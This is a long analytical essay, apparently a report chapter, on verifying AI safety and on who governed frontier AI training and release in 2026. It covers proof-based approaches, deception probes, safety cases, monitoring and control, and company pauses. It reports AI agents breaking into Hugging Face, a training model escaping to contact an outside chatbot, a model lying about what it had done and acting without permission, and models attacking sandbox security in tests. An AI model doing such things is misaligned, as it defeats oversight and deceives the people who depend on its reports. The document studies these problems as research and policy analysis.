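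The "guaranteed safe AI" programme tries to prove that an AI system's actions will have acceptable outcomes, without proving anything about the model itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes an approach that requires a mathematical model of the part of the world the system will affect, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's actions will stay within the specification. For instance, an AI system that runs a power grid would have to supply a proof with each control program it writes, showing that the grid's frequency stays within limits in every condition the world model allows. Operators would reject any program without such a proof, and they would not need to know how the AI system works or what it is trying to do. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59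 million for a programme of this kind, led by Dalrymple.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objected that the proof would apply only to the world model, and that nobody has a good enough one for the threats people fear most. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, scientists would need a model of the human body far beyond anything biologists can build. Supporters answer that a world model can include a wide range of possible outcomes to account for what scientists don't know, and that the proof can guarantee a low probability of harm instead of certain safety. This works reasonably well for a power grid, whose physics engineers understand. But if the range of outcomes is too wide, the verifier will reject every useful action too.

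Progress in 2025 was fastest in writing proofs. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with computer-checked proofs. Another company, Math Inc., used an AI system to complete a computer-checked proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem in about three weeks. Such systems could greatly reduce the 20 person-years that a project like seL4 requires. They do much less to answer Dickson's objection, because checking a proof does not show that the theorem describes the danger.

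For now, proofs may therefore be most useful for the software that confines a model. A developer could try to prove that a program can send data out only through one guarded channel. That claim is narrow enough to specify, although it still depends on the hardware.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can also inspect the numbers that a model computes as it works. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that accompanies deception. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews findings from such methods. In one study, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Another study found that some models' internal tendency to refuse a harmful request collapsed just before they answered, which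 nobody could have seen from the answers alone.

In a third experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's internals found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not. The successful teams had also seen the training data, so the result does not show how much examining the internals helped.

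When deception is rare, even a very good probe would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one response in 100,000 is deceptive. In ten million responses, the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones, but it would also flag about 100,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

Showing that a model has no hidden aim is harder still. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap. A probe finds only the pattern that researchers trained it to find. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the overlapping concepts, have done worse than simple probes in several practical tests. A pattern can also appear in every test without helping to cause the behaviour.

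The value of a clean inspection depends on the chance *d* that the inspectors would have found a hidden aim if there was one. Suppose that auditors first put the chance of a hidden aim at 10 per cent and that the inspection never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

0.1(1 − *d*) ÷ [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9].

The chance falls to about 1 per cent if *d* is 90 per cent, but only to about 7 per cent if *d* is 30 per cent, in which case the auditors have learned little from the inspection. Researchers can measure *d* only on models whose aims they already know, usually because they planted those aims themselves. An aim that arose by accident during training might be much harder to find.

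### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the checks that AI rules depend on and those that outsiders can carry out. They listed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks and noted what each explicitly requires, what would have to be true of the model for that requirement to be meaningful, what evidence it accepts, and how much access to the model that evidence requires. They ranked access on a five-step scale that starts with sending the model questions and includes full access to its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

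They then compared the access each rule assumes with what outside evaluators usually get. A row was green if evaluators could routinely check the claims, amber if they could do so partly or under special arrangements, and red if they would need access they do not have. Three rows were red, sixteen were amber, and one had no rating. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, was the only one rated partly green, because it mostly covers measurable properties such as bias and robustness.

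The colour ratings are less objective than they look. California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu coded it red because they think the risk reports presuppose that developers can show a model has no hidden objectives. Someone who sees the law as a disclosure rule would find a much smaller gap. They also write that the law contains no civil penalties, although it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. This was one of only four rows they had checked against the original text, and they relied on secondary sources for the rest.

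Both authors work for the company Lexsi Labs and wrote the paper to argue a position. They tested their result by changing the ratings of five disputed rows, and the gap remained. This is unsurprising, because the result follows from the single premise that outside evaluators cannot now verify that a model has no hidden aim. The evidence from probes and planted objectives supports that premise, and the count of 21 instruments adds little support.

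Seth and Sankarapu's main recommendation does not depend on the count either. They want lawmakers to separate bounded claims that testers can check, such as a limit on bias, from claims that a hidden property is absent. For a specific claim, such as that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, they propose a trial in which independent evaluators repeat three internal checks inside a secure computer. The evaluators would use a probe, replace parts of the model's internal activity to see which parts cause the refusal, and compare the model before and after safety training. The probe and small versions of the replacement test already work on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet on the largest ones. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu would have regulators ask for weaker claims.

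### Safety cases for AI training

A safety case for a frontier model would combine such evidence into one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Once it has that ability, the developer must argue that safeguards will prevent the harm, and that argument applies only where the safeguards are in place. The method is still young, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about it "nascent".

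OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 after several incidents with the company's AI agents, proposed structured safety documents for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce one before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

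Under the guidelines, developers would try to reduce the chance that training produces bad behaviour. People and AI agents would look for tasks that a model could cheat on. The automatic graders that score the model's work would not see its written reasoning, so that training would not teach it to disguise that reasoning. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and would set limits that block further progress. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

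The case also covers containment and monitoring. Developers would keep models in sandboxes (closed computing environments), use their own models to attack those sandboxes, and store records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. If staff did not answer a priority alert in time, the training run would pause automatically.

Someone from another team would have to look for flaws in the case and write a dissent, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team would answer it, and each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could then veto the run. One person would do the job of the red team that Kent recommended for particle colliders, but would still work for the company that wants to train the model.

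Much of this describes good practice, which is not yet an argument that a particular model is safe. The Ministry of Defence's guidance ranks evidence about the process people followed below tests and proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully adopted them. But he did not think they would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because he distrusts safety arguments that go through a list of risks.

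In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine parts of its evidence. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will test:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not bring out such subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

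The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may say when OpenAI's redactions limit its conclusions, but it cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI confirms that information or Apollo can establish it independently. Another evaluator, Goodfire, will examine the models' internals during training.

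### What Anthropic's reports claim and admit

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed published arguments about whether a developer's own models might act against it. The report claims that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It supports this with four weaker claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to produce bad behaviour, the training of the covered models, and tests of their alignment.

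As with the safety arguments for particle colliders, the combined strength of these four arguments depends largely on whether they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and each argument alone would make the odds 4 to 1 against misalignment, a chance of 20 per cent. Four independent arguments would make the odds 4⁴ = 256 to 1, a chance of about 0.4 per cent, but four that shared an assumption could leave the chance near 20 per cent. Anthropic's arguments probably overlap, because the clean record of its earlier models also depends partly on tests that would have detected misalignment.

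The report acknowledges that models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or change suddenly as they grow. If a model were pervasively misaligned without Anthropic knowing, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the company's other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Claude, the model family being assessed, also reviewed the report. Its review may have caught mistakes, but it is not independent evidence.

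Developers also publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic was right to change the estimate, but the earlier estimate rested on similar methods, and neither card gives a number that would let readers compare the two.

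Claims about what the models can do are easier to check. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reached the same conclusion about that model. It also reported that without the product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious computer-security requests less often than any other model compared.

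The card for Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted its conclusion about biological weapons but complained that nobody knew what result would have changed it. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished a biology task within 16 hours without the model, but no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A developer can present these figures as evidence that the model is becoming more dangerous or that it is still limited, so it matters whether the developer sets the threshold before seeing the results.

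Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic had used a sustained doubling in the pace of development as a yardstick in the card for Opus 5.5, and it found no such doubling. Shortly before the November card, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz thought the two were close. An estimate of 1.9 that might be as high as 3 is weak evidence that the true figure is below 2.

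### Bounded claims, layers and monitoring

Defenders of current methods reply that a developer can use a model safely without proving that it has no hidden aim. The developer can make a bounded claim, such as that a model with certain tools, in a certain sandbox and under a certain monitor, will not cause a particular harm. Some researchers call this approach AI control. They assume that the model may be misaligned and ask whether it could defeat the safeguards. Testers can investigate this by having a model try.

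OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a layered approach. The company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on sandboxes with no live internet access. It also monitors models in most settings and has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the sandboxes so that staff can find weaknesses. If one layer fails, another may stop the harm or warn someone in time.

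Adding a monitor as a second layer can greatly reduce the testing needed to support a safety claim. Suppose tests support a limit of at most 1,000 failures in ten million uses of a model. If a monitor catches 99 per cent of those failures, at most 10 get through. By the rule of three, supporting that lower limit by testing the model alone would take 3 million trials without a failure, a hundred times as many as the original limit required. Restricting the claim to a list of forbidden actions also helps, because those actions are much easier to recognise than misalignment in general.

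But the 99 per cent figure also has to come from tests, and it applies only if the failures in use resemble those in the tests. A model that tries to avoid detection would produce more of the failures that the monitor misses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. OpenAI therefore wants developers to show that they can still monitor a model before it passes an agreed level of capability. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic now checks whether it could still monitor its models before it adopts a major change in training methods.

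Seth and Sankarapu accept that safety cases based on behaviour can work for bounded claims, as they do in aviation. They doubt that the comparison extends to an AI model's hidden aims, because physics limits the ways an aircraft can fail and engineers have catalogued many of them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, also thinks AI companies should learn from nuclear plants and airports. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants several backup systems, so that a human mistake does not lead to disaster, and thinks the companies are not nearly careful enough.

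Monitoring also depends on someone being able to notice a harm and stop it. It works well against an agent that starts deleting files, since staff can pause the agent and restore the files. It is much weaker against a latent harm, such as a subtle flaw that a model writes into software and nobody exploits for years. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the monitor, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

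## Who decided on training and releasing frontier AI models in 2026

Most decisions about frontier models in 2026 were easier to undo than publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell hosted access, in which customers send requests to a model running on computers the company controls. The company can withdraw that access, and it can stop a training run before anyone uses the result. Both companies halted or delayed work in 2026. Their own leaders made nearly all of these decisions, under policies the companies had written and could change.

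### What a company can take back

Nobody can recall published weights, and the people who download them can easily remove the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and his colleagues spent less than $200 to strip the safety training from one of Meta's published Llama 2 models. Publishing weights does benefit outside researchers, who can examine the model, and users, who don't have to depend on a company that might cut them off. Still, a developer can offer hosted access first and publish the weights a year later, but not the reverse. The theory of quasi-option value therefore favours starting with hosted access if the first year is likely to reveal something about the danger.

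Withdrawing hosted access to a model does not undo everything either, because someone may already have trained a second model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it can give the second model the first one's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes tests in which attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for such training. They succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The defences against extraction do not hide the model's ordinary answers, which customers have to see.

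A training run is easy to stop, but stopping a model does not undo any harm it has already done. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### OpenAI's first pause

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said it did this because of the break-in and because early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity ability in its policy.

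Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI did not say who had ordered the pause, but it said it needed a broader approach than the framework. The company therefore wrote new requirements after the incident and decided for itself when it had met them.

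OpenAI isolated the programs that run a model's code so that one compromised program could not reach the internet by itself. It also widened its monitoring, which before July had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had left out some training and testing with tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to other automated systems for investigation. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical breach is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that teams could not proceed until they met these requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

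OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to resume the large training run, which it restarted on 28 August. A White House official told reporters that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Releasing Astra with limits

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. A model can qualify by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had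 reported. In a separate exercise, it escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

OpenAI's standard for release was that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It published several results in support, but no figure for the remaining risk and no figure for how much risk would be too much. In one test, people or programs tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking. It refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

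1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup> ≈ 59 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also used filters outside the model and watched high-risk accounts more closely, but someone still had to judge whether all the safeguards together were enough.

OpenAI also tested for the behaviour that had caused trouble in July. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence about a known failure, but weaker evidence about failures nobody had yet seen.

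OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people who defend computer systems. Like building a tenth of a project first, this let the company learn while a mistake would probably still be small.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI tracks abilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The damage from leaded petrol was irremediable for many children, but nobody could measure it in 1925. A slow harm from AI could fall outside the framework for the same reason. OpenAI handles persuasion, for instance, under other policies.

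### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error in OpenAI's network and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that an AI monitor detected the breach, and that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

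OpenAI later introduced a system called Control Room, which makes a halt easier to enforce. The software that runs a research model has to get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. Once someone orders a stop, the model stops producing answers within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

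OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described how the company had used its strongest models to attack the new defences. Among other results, it reported escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Finding these weaknesses was useful, but OpenAI published them three weeks after training had resumed, too late for outsiders to use them in arguing against the restart.

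Meanwhile OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that caused the September halt. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI judged the model by whether it was at least as well aligned as its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra's good results at the start of September had not carried over to the new version.

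This was OpenAI's clearest case of internal tests stopping a release before customers could be harmed. The decision was relatively easy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated it as routine because the model would not have been good for users. The decision would be harder for a model that customers liked and whose danger they could not see.

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High, the next level down, in biology and chemistry. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was OpenAI's first public model rated High for the ability to speed up AI development. The company had commercial reasons to hurry. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and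 that Anthropic was about to go public.

### Reviews at each stage

The day after the release, OpenAI described the three stages it now takes a model through. During research, it trains and tests the model in sandboxes. Employees then use the model for practical work, which OpenAI calls internal deployment. In external deployment, customers get access. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the product.

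Sweden's radiation regulator proposed similar staged reviews for the waste repository at Forsmark. Both arrangements require a decision before each step that is harder to reverse. But the Swedish waste company has to satisfy a regulator, while OpenAI reviews its own models, and the senior staff who can veto a training run are its employees. OpenAI's wording also leaves room for discretion, since the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, may oversee them.

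### Anthropic's pledge and Amodei's essays

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. The company argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it about the others, and none would pause if they all accepted it.

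In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. A month later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He pointed to how fast AI had advanced since the summer.

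In November Anthropic announced its own delay, postponing pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better, since theft of the weights would be as irreversible as publishing them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, no particular incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

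Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists five:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block an unsafe model
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of employees
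- a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop its successors
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. Even if building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. In two months, people could discover that a model often lies about its work, but they would probably miss a flaw that took a year to appear.

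Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained how Anthropic would find out if that belief was wrong. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thought the proposal was too weak and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made the opposite complaint, arguing that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that the largest companies would write the rules to keep smaller ones out.

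### Who outside can check or refuse

Outsiders had several ways to influence these decisions in 2026, but few of them included the power to say no.

| Body or rule | Checks evidence | Exercises judgement | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Yes, on agreed questions | Yes, in their reports | No |
| White House accord | Yes, through an auditor the company chooses | Yes, through a committee of the company's board | The accord does not say |
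| US government, mid-2026 | Yes, including classified cyber tests | Yes | In practice, yes |
| Planned industry standards body | Undecided | Would set standards | Undecided |
| California's frontier AI law | Mainly requires disclosure | Little | No, but the state can seek fines |
| State lawsuits | Yes, in court | Yes | Yes, if a judge grants an order |

In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and Altman made the same promise. OpenAI signed its first four agreements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on 16 November. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day, so the evaluators' work could hardly have affected the decision to release it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and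 Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

The access fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in the same story, reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that no standards for such evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Publication does give the evaluators one source of influence, because OpenAI would find it harder to defend a release if METR had publicly reported that the company's monitoring did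 not work.

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page document describes four layers of checks. The company sets up internal controls, and an internal team checks whether they work. An external auditor tests them independently, and an independent committee of the company's board makes sure management fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. The National Law Review points out that it sets no rules for the auditor's qualifications or independence, does not require companies to publish the results, and leaves open what the committee must do about a serious problem. It does suggest that lawmakers might eventually make the four steps compulsory.

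The US government came closest to using an outside veto. In May, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, spoke of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reports that developers could voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Officials would use classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models the order covered, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government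 access to frontier AI models*.

In practice the government went further. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser on AI, reports that within weeks the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable and that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The author called this a licensing system in which nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. The author seems to have ties to OpenAI, since a disclaimer says the essay does not give the company's view. Still, the complaint is a strong one, because a developer can't supply the evidence that would change an official's mind if the official doesn't know what it would be. The author also argued that delay is expensive, because a model earns back much of its cost in its first few months, and that developers need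 large-scale use to improve their safeguards.

The withdrawal of Fable also showed that a government's ability to withdraw a model depends on how the company released it. Customers were already using Fable, but they reached it through Anthropic's service, so the government could still cut them off. If Anthropic had published the weights, people who had downloaded them could have kept using the model after an order to withdraw it.

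Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Shared standards could help with the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge, because each company would know what the other two had agreed to. But the companies would be writing their own rules, and competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law.

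California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain in it how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the basis for internal decisions. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic also has one document for California and another that it takes more seriously. A regulator who reads only the legal filing may therefore miss the rules that a company uses to make decisions.

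State attorneys general can also go to court. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the July break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In September, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party approved its safeguards. A judge could order that, but the company has most of the evidence and employs many of the experts, much the same difficulty faced by a judge asked to stop the Large Hadron Collider.

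### Internal judgement or private power

The pauses are evidence that internal judgement can work. OpenAI accepted delays and large computing costs, found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before its customers did, and had better controls after each halt. Its staff had the relevant data within minutes, faster than any legislature or court could have obtained it. Anthropic delayed pretraining without waiting for an accident.

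Companies are more likely to announce a pause than to disclose that someone asked for one and was overruled, so the public record probably makes their internal judgement look better than it is. Both of OpenAI's training pauses came after a model had got past its restrictions. The September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI released a more capable model less than two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra.

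The critics' deeper objection is about who should have authority. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an uncontrolled race is dangerous but does not think Amodei should set the pace. Anthropic was winning that race in September and preparing to sell shares, and a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. Amodei's warning may still be true and sincere, but these interests are a good reason not to let him decide when the industry has slowed enough.

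OpenAI has accepted part of this objection. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company saying that any move to fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is not capable of such self-improvement, but it rated the model High for speeding up AI development and released it without a vote by any public body.

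Good judgement inside each company would also not be enough if a single dangerous release could do the damage. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five companies each develop a dangerous model, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing its model to be safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

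1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41 per cent.

A pause at one company does little to reduce this figure. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing to slow down.

Suppose a regulator must also approve each release and independently makes the same mistake 10 per cent of the time. Each company then has a 1 per cent chance of releasing its dangerous model, and the overall chance of a dangerous release falls to about 5 per cent. This partly answers Le Pogam's objection, because a regulator's mistake would do harm only if a company had already made the same one. If the regulator relied on the companies' own tests, their mistakes would no longer be independent and the benefit would shrink. The regulator would also block some safe models, as the US government may have done in the summer, so developers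 would need to know what evidence it required and how to appeal.

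## Superintelligence: expert consensus, public consent and decisions left to aligned AI

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". It would cover a whole kind of AI before anyone has built it, whereas a regulator that approves releases judges one model at a time.

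The launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusual mix of early signatories, including the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and signatory, said that it was not a ban in the usual sense and simply required adequate safety measures. That description leaves out public buy-in, which the public could withhold even from a system that passed every safety test.

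### What would count as a scientific consensus

Under this wording, scientists must agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that a safe method exists. That is partly a prediction about how companies and governments will behave under commercial and military pressure, a subject on which AI researchers have no special expertise.

Someone must also decide whose opinion counts and how much agreement is enough. Even what most people would call a broad consensus can leave a large risk. If 90 per cent of experts see no risk of extinction and the other 10 per cent put the risk at one in ten, the average estimate is 1 per cent, or about 80 million expected deaths. Actual opinion is more divided. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, cited by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,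 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

Many of the best-informed experts work for companies that hope to build superintelligence, much as the physicists who reviewed CERN's collider worked at CERN. An international panel that published its members' dissents would be a better judge than a survey or a petition. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it summarises evidence and cannot declare such a condition met.

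Even a perfect panel of experts could not settle alone whether to build superintelligence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. Developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists can estimate that risk, but they have no authority to accept it for everyone else.

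### What the polls measure

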